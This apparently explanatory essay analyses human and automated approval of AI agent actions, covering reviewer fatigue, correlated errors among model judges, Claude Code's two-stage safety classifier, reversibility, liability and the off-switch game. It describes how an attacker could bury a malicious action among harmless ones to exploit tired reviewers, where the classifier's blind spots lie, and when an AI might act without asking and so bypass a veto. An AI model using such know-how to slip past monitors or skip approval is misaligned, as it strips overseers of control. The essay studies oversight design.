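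The people who judged every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreaching actions than the group with rules, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more. Yan's counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40%, so the people who judged every action would have blocked roughly 60% and the automated reviewer roughly 54%.

Some approvals counted as misses may have been deliberate, since a participant could notice that the agent was doing something extra and be happy to let it. People also differ over what is too risky. When Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. A measured detection rate therefore depends partly on who decided which actions were harmful.

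Oversight also helped in a study of manipulative web design, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Participants did eight web tasks alone and watched Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, do eight others. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Operator was the best of the tested agents at avoiding such designs, so some of the benefit may have come from the agent rather than the person overseeing it.

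The detection rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and in Yan's are three to six times the 13.6% that Anthropic reported, probably in part because harm was more common in those experiments. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful and more than a third of the actions in Yan's were overreaching, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Participants in both experiments were also mainly there to supervise an agent, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get through a coding task that the prompts kept interrupting. Programmers at work resemble Anthropic's testers in both respects, although they have more to lose.

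### When more review makes reviewers worse

If reviewing tires people, each review takes time and makes later reviews less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight.

Turan's simulation of approval gates shows how this could change the best policy. The automated guard sends the actions with the highest risk scores to a person, who catches every harmful one until they reach a capacity of K reviews. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. At the nth review it is

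r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K)).

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is down to 20% by the 65th review. The table shows the share of harmful actions that get through, either because the guard never sends them for review or because the tired reviewer misses them.

| Reviewer's capacity (K) | Best share of actions to send | Harmful actions that run at the best share | Harmful actions that run if everything is sent |
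|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan assumed a reviewer who never tired or made mistakes, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer. If the reviewer tires, sending everything lets more harm through than sending about two-thirds.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, so the 64% and 72% are simulation results and shouldn't serve as targets for a real system. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The formula doesn't include recovery, so a break or a night's sleep would make no difference in the model.

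The result also depends on how well the guard separates risky actions from safe ones. If the guard chose at random which actions to send for review, sending more would always catch more harm on average, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one harmful action in five. Sending fewer actions helps only if those that skip review are mostly harmless.

An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. If the guard sends the reviewer 88% of harmless actions, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100. The chance of success then rises, and with about 250 it reaches roughly 80%, the ceiling under either policy, so sending fewer actions makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent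 it.

Anthropic's results fit the idea that reviewers get worse with workload, but Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better reviews. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked less overreach than the people who judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. In this group, 148 overreaching actions ran, 133 of them because a participant approved them when asked. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. An experiment to find the curve that Turan had to assume would need to vary only the workload and measure false blocks as well as misses.

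## What several reviewers achieve together

An organization that doubts its reviewer can add a second one, but the effect depends on how it combines their verdicts. If either reviewer can block an action alone, a harmful action runs only when both miss it, but a good action runs only when both approve it. If both must agree to block, they stop a good action only when both misjudge it, but a harmful action runs whenever either misses it.

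For two equally skilled reviewers who make their mistakes independently, the pair's detection and false-block rates are

1 − (1 − d)² and 1 − (1 − f)² if any may block,

d² and f² if all must agree.

The table applies these rules to the running example, assuming review is free. It also includes a majority vote among three reviewers and a pair of reviewers who differ in skill.

| Reviewers | d | f | Mean | Standard deviation |
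|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong | 90% | 0.5% | 0.885 | 3.19 |
| Two strong, any may block | 99% | 1.0% | 0.970 | 1.02 |
| Two strong, all must agree | 81% | 0.0025% | 0.800 | 4.40 |
| Three strong, two must agree | 97.2% | 0.0075% | 0.962 | 1.69 |
| One strong and one weak, any may block | 91.5% | 3.5% | 0.871 | 2.95 |

A second strong veto raises the mean by 0.085 and cuts the standard deviation by two-thirds. Requiring both reviewers to agree before blocking an action lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, because a strong reviewer already blocks so few good actions that the requirement can prevent few mistaken vetoes.

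Adding the weak reviewer's veto to the strong one's lowers the mean outcome, even though it prevents some extra harm. Only about one in 1,000 of the actions the strong reviewer approves is harmful, and at that rate the weak reviewer stops more good than harm.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same two rules as ways of organizing a company or a whole economy. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz consider investment projects that fallible people must accept or reject. In a hierarchy, a lower office passes the projects it accepts to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other.

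If each screen accepts a given project with probability q, the hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability q + (1 − q)q, or 2q − q². The hierarchy is therefore the "any may block" rule, and the polyarchy is the rule that "all must agree" to block. Here q is 1 − f for a good action and 1 − d for a harmful one.

The polyarchy's probability of accepting a project is higher than the hierarchy's by 2q(1 − q), which is positive for any project that a screen might either accept or reject. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects and more bad ones, wherever the line between good and bad is drawn.

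That difference, 2q(1 − q), is also the chance that two reviewers disagree. Both rules follow a unanimous verdict, so they differ only over mixed reviews, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. The polyarchy does better by

2f(1 − f)(1 − p)g − 2d(1 − d)pL,

which is what the actions with mixed reviews would bring if they ran. With two strong reviewers, 1% of good actions and 18% of harmful ones get a mixed review. At a harm rate of 1%, letting all of these run would lose 0.17 per proposal, so the hierarchy is better. As harm gets rarer, more of the mixed reviews are false alarms. The polyarchy becomes better when fewer than about one proposal in 1,800 is harmful, which is why better initial projects favour it.

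An AI agent can be seen as the first screen in a hierarchy, because it considers possible actions and proposes only some of them. The human reviewer is the second screen. The harm rate p is the rate of harm among the actions the AI proposes. A better AI leaves later reviewers with less harm to catch and more good work that they could block by mistake.

Each strong reviewer cuts the ratio of harmful to good actions about tenfold. If review is free and any reviewer may block an action, the best number of strong reviewers is three at a harm rate of 1%, two at 0.1%, one at 0.01% and none at 0.001%. An AI whose proposals have a tenth of the harm rate therefore needs one fewer strong reviewer.

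### Reviewers who adjust to each other

These comparisons keep each reviewer's rates fixed, but a sensible reviewer would take the other into account. Sah and Stiglitz let each firm choose its own cut-off and found that firms in a polyarchy demand stronger evidence before accepting a project than those in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they accept and some of the projects they see are another firm's rejects. Reviewers with a veto should therefore block more readily when a block needs everyone's agreement, and less readily when any one of them can block alone.

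In the running example, the best cut-off for a lone reviewer with a d′ of 2 gives 0.674 per action. If a second reviewer with the same d′ uses the same cut-off, the result stays at about 0.67 under either rule. At that cut-off, each reviewer is as likely to miss a harmful action as to block a good one, so a disagreement between them doesn't indicate whether the action is harmful. If both move to the cut-off that is best for the pair, the result rises to 0.767 under either rule.

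The pair would do better still if they shared how suspicious each of them is. By adding their scores and applying one cut-off, they would achieve about 0.83. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers pass on only a yes or a no, because explaining everything one knows takes time and rarely succeeds completely.

Adjustable cut-offs can also change which rule is better. In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, where good and bad projects have equal stakes and errors of judgement are uniformly distributed, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good, the opposite of what we would expect from fixed error rates. This reversal isn't general. With the bell curves used here and a harm rate of 0.1%, the best common cut-off gives 0.948 if all reviewers must agree to block an action and 0.940 if any one of them may block it, so requiring agreement is still better for a safer AI.

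### How many reviewers to pay for

With enough free reviewers, an organization could make almost perfect decisions by choosing a suitable voting rule. The cost of review is what prevents this, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, calculate the best number of reviewers when each review has a price. A hierarchy with n levels reviews a project an average of

1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹

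times, because each level sees only what the previous ones accepted. They find that a hierarchy should have fewer levels if projects are better or if review costs more. A polyarchy should have fewer units if review costs more, but more units if projects are better.

If a good action in the running example saves ten minutes, a second strong reviewer is worth up to 52 seconds for each action that reaches them, compared with almost nine minutes for the first. A third is worth 2.5 seconds. If the AI's harm rate falls to 0.1%, the second is worth only about 2.4 seconds. Few people could read a command and understand its consequences that quickly, although a classifier might.

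The second reviewer's workload also depends on the rule. If any reviewer can block a proposal, the second must check the 98.6% that the first approved. If all must agree to block it, the second checks only the 1.4% that the first blocked, and so has time to be slow and thorough.

Sah and Stiglitz also consider committees, in which all members review each project at the same time. A committee can use any voting rule, and a majority vote is best when members make both kinds of mistake equally often and the average value of unscreened projects is zero. Committees need more reviews than the sequential arrangements, but members don't have to wait for one another's verdicts.

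### A two-stage classifier

Claude Code's automated reviewer is a working example of "all must agree to block". As Anthropic described it in March 2026, a fast first stage is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict. If it blocks, a second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and the action runs if the second stage approves.

| | Good actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Expected value, L = 50 | Expected value, L = 100 |
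|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 0.873 | 0.840 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 0.901 | 0.816 |

The expected values assume a harm rate of 1% and a g of 1, with review free. The second stage saves 8.1% of good actions and lets through another 10.4% of harmful ones, so it raises the expected value only if

(1 − p)g × 0.081 > pL × 0.104.

At a harm rate of 1%, L must therefore be below about 77 times g. In the running example, L is 100 times g, so the first stage would do slightly better alone.

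That limit is calculated as if the agent could not retry after a refusal. If a retry recovers 90% of the gain, preventing a false block saves only a tenth as much, and the limit falls from 77 to about 8. The case for the second stage is therefore weaker when retries recover most of the gain.

The case for the second stage is stronger if harm is much rarer than 1%, as it may be in ordinary use. At a harm rate of 0.01%, the limit would be about 780 even if retries took little effort. False blocks also count towards the 20 refusals after which Claude Code stops and asks the user. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 235 reviewed actions on average with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Using only the first stage would therefore bring back many of the interruptions that the classifier was meant to remove.

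The figure of 77 is rough, because both miss rates come from the same 52 harmful actions. The second stage let through about five more of them than the first. If the difference had been three instead of five, the limit would have been about 139. On a larger set of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose only from 1.8% to 5.7%, which would put the limit at about 206.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A second stage that consistently made this error would keep allowing the same kind of harmful action.

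### When an alarm chooses what a person sees

The second reviewer may also be a person who looks only when an automatic alarm sounds, then checks the warning and decides what to do. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, called this role the alerted monitor and gave examples from factories, cockpits and power plants. Designers usually set the alarm's cut-off to give the best results for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory to show that this setting isn't the best for the alarm and the person together.

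The best setting for the alarm depends on how much the person can check. Suppose the alarm has a d′ of 2 and 1% of actions are harmful. If the alarm works alone, its best setting flags 16% of good actions. If a tireless person with equal skill and independent judgement checks every alarm, and both use the same cut-off, the alarm should flag 32% of good actions, because the person can clear most of the false alarms.

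Suppose instead that the person never misjudges an action they read, but has time to read only 10% of proposals and approves the rest unread. At the setting that is best for the alarm alone, it flags nearly 17% of proposals, the person reads 60% of those, and together they stop 51% of harmful actions. If the alarm were set to flag only 10% of proposals, they would stop 75%. The expected value would rise from 0.50 to 0.74, even though the alarm itself would detect fewer harmful actions.

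*On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments* (2015) found the first of these effects in a test where people corrected a computer's attempts to locate objects in images. The more time people had, the more it helped to choose a detection threshold that made the computer's initial output less accurate. The threshold determined which images people saw, so it affected their contribution as well as the computer's.

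Wickens and Colcombe cite Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an alarm may outperform the same person without one only when false alarms are fairly rare. Wickens and Colcombe also report that people may keep depending on an aid whose accuracy is below about 75%, even though they would do better to ignore it.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second veto helps much more when the reviewers miss different things. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who monitored a system alongside an automatic alarm. The person and the alarm received separate, partly overlapping or fully dependent information. The more their information overlapped, the worse they were together at telling normal states from abnormal ones. When the information was more dependent, which Elvers and Elrif considered closer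 to real life, the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

The usual measure of overlap between two reviewers' mistakes is their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both reviewers miss a harmful action is then

(1 − d)² + ρd(1 − d).

The next table applies this to two strong reviewers in the running example when either can block, assuming that false blocks are as correlated as misses.

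| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Harmful actions that both miss | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.970 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.953 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.936 | 2.17 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 0.922 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.885 | 3.19 |

The second reviewer's contribution to the mean is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. At a correlation of 0.56, the pair loses 56% of that contribution and about two-thirds of the reduction in the standard deviation, compared with uncorrelated errors. If all reviewers must agree to block an action, shared errors instead improve detection, because the reviewers tend to catch the same harmful actions, but they also lead to more false blocks.

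In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses was better on 400 items. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. On 300 safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60.

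Choosing models from different companies did little to avoid this. In a larger group of six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairs that combined a leading model with a smaller open-weight model (one anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07.

Earlier work had found the same pattern in multiple-choice answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 models on another. On the first set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that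 models that failed the same legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A veto's miss rate depends on how often both reviewers are wrong at once, which the correlation measures. These agreement rates don't translate directly into a miss rate, because two reviewers who both wrongly approve an action always agree, since there is only one wrong answer to give.

Adding more reviewers with the same weaknesses soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of real ones:

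k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For the nine models, the result is about 2.2, and at that correlation adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Nine vetoes would protect no better than one against errors that all the models share. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

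People's errors seem to be less correlated than AI models' errors. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while earlier research had typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these studies tested reviewers on an agent's actions, so the correlations for approval decisions could be higher or lower.

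An organization can look for reviewers who fail differently, but company names and surface differences are a poor guide. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed 38 models' answers together to measure how much structure their writing shared, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The rate of shared mistakes above chance was about half as high in the pairs whose writing shared the least structure as in the pairs whose writing shared the most. There was almost no such difference between the pairs least and most similar in meaning. The link between shared structure and shared mistakes was modest once they allowed for ability and meaning, so directly testing which mistakes two reviewers share would be more reliable.

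Adding a reviewer that makes different mistakes also may not help if it makes too many of them. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five open-weight models to the six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5% of the 400 test items, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

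Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with its classifier allows a similar calculation for a person and a classifier. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so giving both a veto would have raised detection from 89.0% to just 89.6%. With the 3% false-block rate assumed earlier for the testers, adding their veto would lower the expected value in the running example from 0.876 to 0.852.

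## What it costs that an executed action cannot be undone

Adding reviewers reduces the number of harmful actions that run, but it does nothing about the ones that still get through. A power to undo would. Suppose somebody can recover a share r of each loss the reviewer misses, for example by restoring a backup. The mean outcome then rises by

p(1 − d)rL.

If r is one half, the running example gains 0.05 per action with the strong reviewer and 0.425 with the weak one. If a good action saves ten minutes, this kind of recovery is worth up to 30 seconds per action with the strong reviewer and just over four minutes with the weak one. The gain is proportional to the miss rate, so being able to undo actions is worth more when the reviewer misses more.

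Review also helps less when actions are easy to undo. Recovering half of every loss has the same effect as halving L, so the weak reviewer's improvement over no review falls from 0.12 to 0.045. If more than about 80% of each loss is recoverable, the weak reviewer is worse than no review, which is one reason programmers let agents edit files under version control without asking. A reviewer who can adjust their cut-off should block fewer actions when losses are recoverable. With d′ = 2 and half of each loss recoverable, the best cut-off catches 74% of harmful actions instead of 84%, and blocks 9% of good ones instead of 16%.

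*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade on its own and how far someone could undo it by trying. AI agents' actions cover most of that range. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that commit code, modify orders, trigger payments and send emails. A payment falls somewhere between a code change and a sent email, because recovering it may depend on the recipient.

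Recovery also requires someone to notice the damage in time. If a company discovers half of its agent's wrongful deletions before the backups expire, and can restore 90% of the data lost in each of those, r is only 45%.

### Two kinds of recovery with the same average

Recovering half of every loss raises the mean by as much as fully recovering half of the losses, but it reduces the variance more. Halving every loss cuts bL², the term that accounts for most of the variance, to a quarter of its original value, while removing half of the losses cuts it only to a half.

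| Recovery | Mean, strong reviewer | Standard deviation | Mean, weak reviewer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 3.19 | 0.110 | 9.27 |
| Half of every loss | 0.935 | 1.62 | 0.535 | 4.68 |
| All of half the losses | 0.935 | 2.26 | 0.535 | 6.57 |

Somebody who dislikes variance should therefore prefer partial recovery from every loss. But if a loss of 50 would end a project as surely as a loss of 100, partial recovery doesn't help the project survive. Full recovery from half of the losses would raise the average length of a run with the strong reviewer from 1,000 actions to 2,000.

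The losses that people can undo may also be the small ones. In the earlier example of many harms of 10 and a few of 910, reversing every harm of 10 would remove only 9% of the total damage and barely change the spread.

### The value of "not yet"

Someone who can't undo an action may still be able to postpone it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for the development of natural areas. A planner who leaves a valley wild can still build on it later, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness after learning how much it was worth. Planners who ignore the chance of learning more will therefore build too readily, even if they care only about the average outcome. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result, also in 1974.

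A teaching example by the economist Zhao compares investing now with waiting a year. A project costs 84 and will pay either 5 or 15 a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, those payments are worth 50 or 150, so investing now brings an average profit of 100 − 84 = 16. An investor who waits a year to learn which payment it will be invests only in the good case, for a profit of 66. Since the good case has a probability of one half, waiting brings an average profit of 33, which is worth 30 today after discounting by a year's interest, compared with 16 from investing now.

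The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to delete old customer records. If nobody needs the records, the deletion gains g = 1, and if somebody does, it loses L = 100. Let x be the chance that somebody needs them. The reviewer can ask the records' owner and wait a day for the answer, at a cost w of 0.1. The average outcomes are

- (1 − x)g − xL for running the deletion now,
- (1 − x)g − w for waiting and then deciding,
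- 0 for refusing permanently.

| Chance of harm (x) | Run now | Wait, then decide | Refuse permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2% | −1.02 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 95% | −94.95 | −0.05 | 0 |

Waiting is better than running the action now if xL is greater than w, and better than refusing permanently if (1 − x)g is greater than w. It is therefore the best choice when x, the chance of harm, is between 0.1% and 90%. A reviewer who could only approve the action or refuse it permanently would have to switch from approving to refusing at about 1%.

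The gain g doesn't appear in the comparison between running the action now and waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) finds the same for companies deciding when to invest. A company should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The version published in 1983 calls this the "bad news principle", meaning that only possible bad news affects whether to wait. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains that a company that invests now and one that waits for good news both collect the profits that follow the good news, so those profits cancel out of the comparison.

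If g were 50 instead of 1 and the loss from delay stayed the same, running the deletion now and waiting would each be worth about 49 more, so the reviewer should still wait at a 0.5% chance of harm. But if a day's delay lost a tenth of the gain, waiting would give up about 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, and the reviewer should approve at once.

Bernanke also shows that waiting can be right even when no option would lose money. In one of his examples, investors don't know whether a new cartel of energy exporters will last. Energy-saving machines are the better investment if the cartel lasts, and energy-intensive ones are better if it collapses. Both kinds make a profit in either case and idle money earns nothing, yet investors may do best to build neither until the cartel's future is clearer. A reviewer may similarly have reason to hold back an action that would improve on the status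 quo if taking it would rule out a better one.

Over a stream of actions, a veto that delays an action can be worth much more than one that blocks it permanently. If every block is final, a reviewer with d′ = 2 can achieve a mean of at most 0.674 per action at a harm rate of 1%. If each block instead subtracts 0.1 and reveals whether the action is harmful, the same cut-off gives 0.816, because the good actions eventually run. False blocks now lose a tenth as much value, so the reviewer can also use a much stricter cut-off. The best one delays 56% of good actions and catches 98% of harmful ones, which raises the mean to 0.918 and lowers the standard deviation from 4.0 to 1.3.

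Those figures hold only if waiting does little damage and provides useful information. The damage can grow quickly when many requests arrive together, as it did with Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco power failure. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. At a 0.5% chance of harm, the reviewer should wait for the records' owner only if there is at least a 20% chance of getting an answer. If 80% of the loss were recoverable afterwards, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if an answer were certain to come.

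The case for waiting is also less clear when people can choose how much to do, not just whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more of these problems than economists had recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later. A veto avoids most of this difficulty because each proposal either runs or doesn't.

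### When blocking does the damage

Refusing an action can be the irreversible choice. For example, a government may have to decide whether to limit pollution that may be destroying a lake. It can lift the limits if it later learns they were unnecessary, but it can't bring the lake back if the lake dies while it waits for better evidence.

A reviewer could face the same problem with an agent that guards a company's computers. Suppose the agent detects signs of an intruder and proposes to disconnect a server. Disconnecting it for an hour loses the company 1, and staff can reconnect it once they have investigated. If there is an intruder and the server stays connected, the intruder copies data worth 100. With a 10% chance of an intruder, blocking the proposal loses 10 on average and approving it loses 1. The reviewer should approve if the chance is above 1%, even if the alarm is probably false.

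To include such cases in the break-even condition, let h be the loss that follows when the reviewer blocks an action. Outcomes are now measured from how things stood before the trouble began, so the status quo is worth −h. A false block loses g + h, and a correct block saves only L − h. When review is free, a reviewer improves on no review if

d/f > (1 − p)(g + h) / (p(L − h)).

This holds as long as h is smaller than L. If h is larger, even a harmful action is better than doing nothing, so every block makes the outcome worse.

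With h = 10 in the running example, the right side rises from 0.99 to 12.1. The weak reviewer's ratio is 5, so their veto now lowers the average outcome. Their veto lowers the average whenever h is above about 3.9, while the strong reviewer's veto raises it until h reaches about 64. The chance of harm that justifies blocking a single action also rises, from about 1% to (g + h)/(g + L), or about 11%.

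The safer default also changes, because it is whichever one leads to a reversible outcome when nobody answers. Under management by consent, the server stays connected if the reviewer is absent, and the thief copies the data. Management by exception is safer in this case because the agent disconnects the server unless somebody objects, and a person who disagrees can reconnect it later.

### Prevention, repair and compensation

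Societies also choose between preventing harm through regulation and making those responsible pay for it afterwards through liability. A law requiring human approval for certain AI actions would be safety regulation. Under liability, a company could decide how much review to use but would have to pay for any damage its agent did. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

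Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about their own risks than a regulator does. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator can't tell companies apart, so it sets one standard to suit the average risk. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. For example, a rule that a person must approve every payment might waste time at a company whose agent issues small refunds and provide too little protection at one whose agent moves millions.

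Regulation has the advantage when companies can avoid paying. Suppose a company has assets of 40 and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit if its agent causes a loss of 100. It expects to pay only 20, so if it cares only about its own losses, it will choose the cut-off that suits an L of 20. With d′ = 2 and a harm rate of 1%, its reviewer will catch 58% of harmful actions instead of 84%. Counting everyone's losses, the average outcome falls from 0.67 to 0.53. Doubling the damages, which could otherwise correct for the missing lawsuits, wouldn't help here because the company can't pay even the original 100.

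Compensation also differs from repair. Restoring a deleted database recovers something of value, whereas paying its owner only moves the loss to somebody else. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. On that estimate, fully compensating a loss of 100 brings the total cost to about 200. Shavell concludes that the main benefit of liability must be the incentive to take care, since insurance compensates victims more cheaply.

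However, these costs arise only after harm has occurred, while a reviewer takes time on every proposal. If reviewing an action takes 30 seconds and a good action saves ten minutes, c is 0.05 however rare harm is. Without a reviewer, and with every victim fully compensated, the administrative cost would average 1 per action at a harm rate of 1% and 0.01 at a harm rate of 0.01%. As an AI gets safer, compensating victims therefore becomes less expensive to administer relative to review, provided that those responsible can pay.

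Insurance can reduce the spread of outcomes for a company without preventing any harm. If the premium equalled the expected loss, the company would pay 0.10 per action with the strong reviewer and 0.85 with the weak one. With the strong reviewer, full cover would leave the company's mean at 0.885 and cut its standard deviation from 3.19 to 0.12. The company would still have a reason to pay for a good reviewer, as long as the insurer could see which reviewer was in use. Shavell notes that when insurers can't observe how much care their customers take, full cover weakens the incentive to be careful, so customers usually buy only partial cover. Many customers with the same classifier might also make claims at once, because they share its blind spots.

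The company's choice also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If using the strong reviewer meets that standard, the company can ignore the remaining accidents and count each action as worth 0.985, although its value to society is 0.885. If a person could do the work without the AI for a value of 0.95, the company would still use the AI, even though the person would be better for society. Strict liability, under which the company always pays for the harm it causes, removes this problem if the company has enough money to pay.

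Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts can discourage companies from doing useful things by making verdicts unpredictable. Safety standards set in advance can reduce this effect if meeting them protects a company from some or all of its liability. But full protection would also remove a company's reason to do more than the standard requires.

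Shavell's model usually favours combining regulation with liability, unless liability works perfectly or is too weak to matter. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Companies that provide AI agents in the European Union already face both. Nannini and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act imposes requirements on these companies' systems in advance, including human oversight for those it classes as high-risk, and how the revised Product Liability Directive applies alongside it.

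## How an AI that expects a veto may respond

Most of the calculations so far treat the AI's proposals as fixed, whatever the reviewer does. But an AI that can predict the reviewer's response may propose different actions or look for ways to act without approval. Economists and AI researchers have modelled both possibilities.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out when an AI would choose to submit to a veto. The AI in the game aims for whatever is best for the person but is unsure of U, the value of its action to them. The person knows U but can't fully explain their preferences to the AI. The AI moves first and can bypass the veto by acting immediately.

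| AI's move | Outcome if the person would refuse | Outcome if the person would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The AI's incentive to ask is the average outcome of asking minus the average outcome of its best alternative:

E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here E is the average over the AI's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U.

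Theorem 1 covers a rational person, who allows an action if U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. The incentive to ask is then never negative. It equals the average gain the AI would give up by switching itself off or the average loss it would risk by acting at once, whichever is smaller. In the running example these are 0.99 and 1, so the incentive is 0.99. If the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive, and asking is better than acting at once or switching itself off. A rational person refuses only bad actions, so an AI that wants the best for them has no reason to avoid a refusal.

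Corollary 1 covers an AI that is certain of U. It can't learn anything from the person's answer, so asking is as good as the alternatives only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the AI is sure that an action is worth 1, and the person refuses 3% of good actions. Asking then brings 0.97 on average, compared with 1 for acting without asking, so an AI that cares only about the person's interests should go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

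Most cases lie between these two. Suppose the AI in the running example knows the reviewer's error rates and puts the chance that a particular action is harmful at x. It should ask the reviewer if x is in the range where that reviewer beats both "allow everything" and "block everything", which is 0.20% to 1.13% for the weak reviewer and about 0.006% to 9% for the strong one. Below that range it should act without asking, and above it, it should switch itself off. But x is only the AI's estimate and may be wrong. If the AI puts the chance of harm at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it bypasses the weak reviewer and the average outcome falls from 0.11 to −0.01. It would still ask the strong reviewer, so a good reviewer gives even a rather overconfident AI a reason to ask.

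Wängberg and colleagues showed that the AI's choice depends on at most five numbers, whatever form its uncertainty takes. These numbers correspond to the AI's estimates of p, g, L, d and f. An AI that wants the best for a person can still come into conflict with them if it has a low opinion of their judgement.

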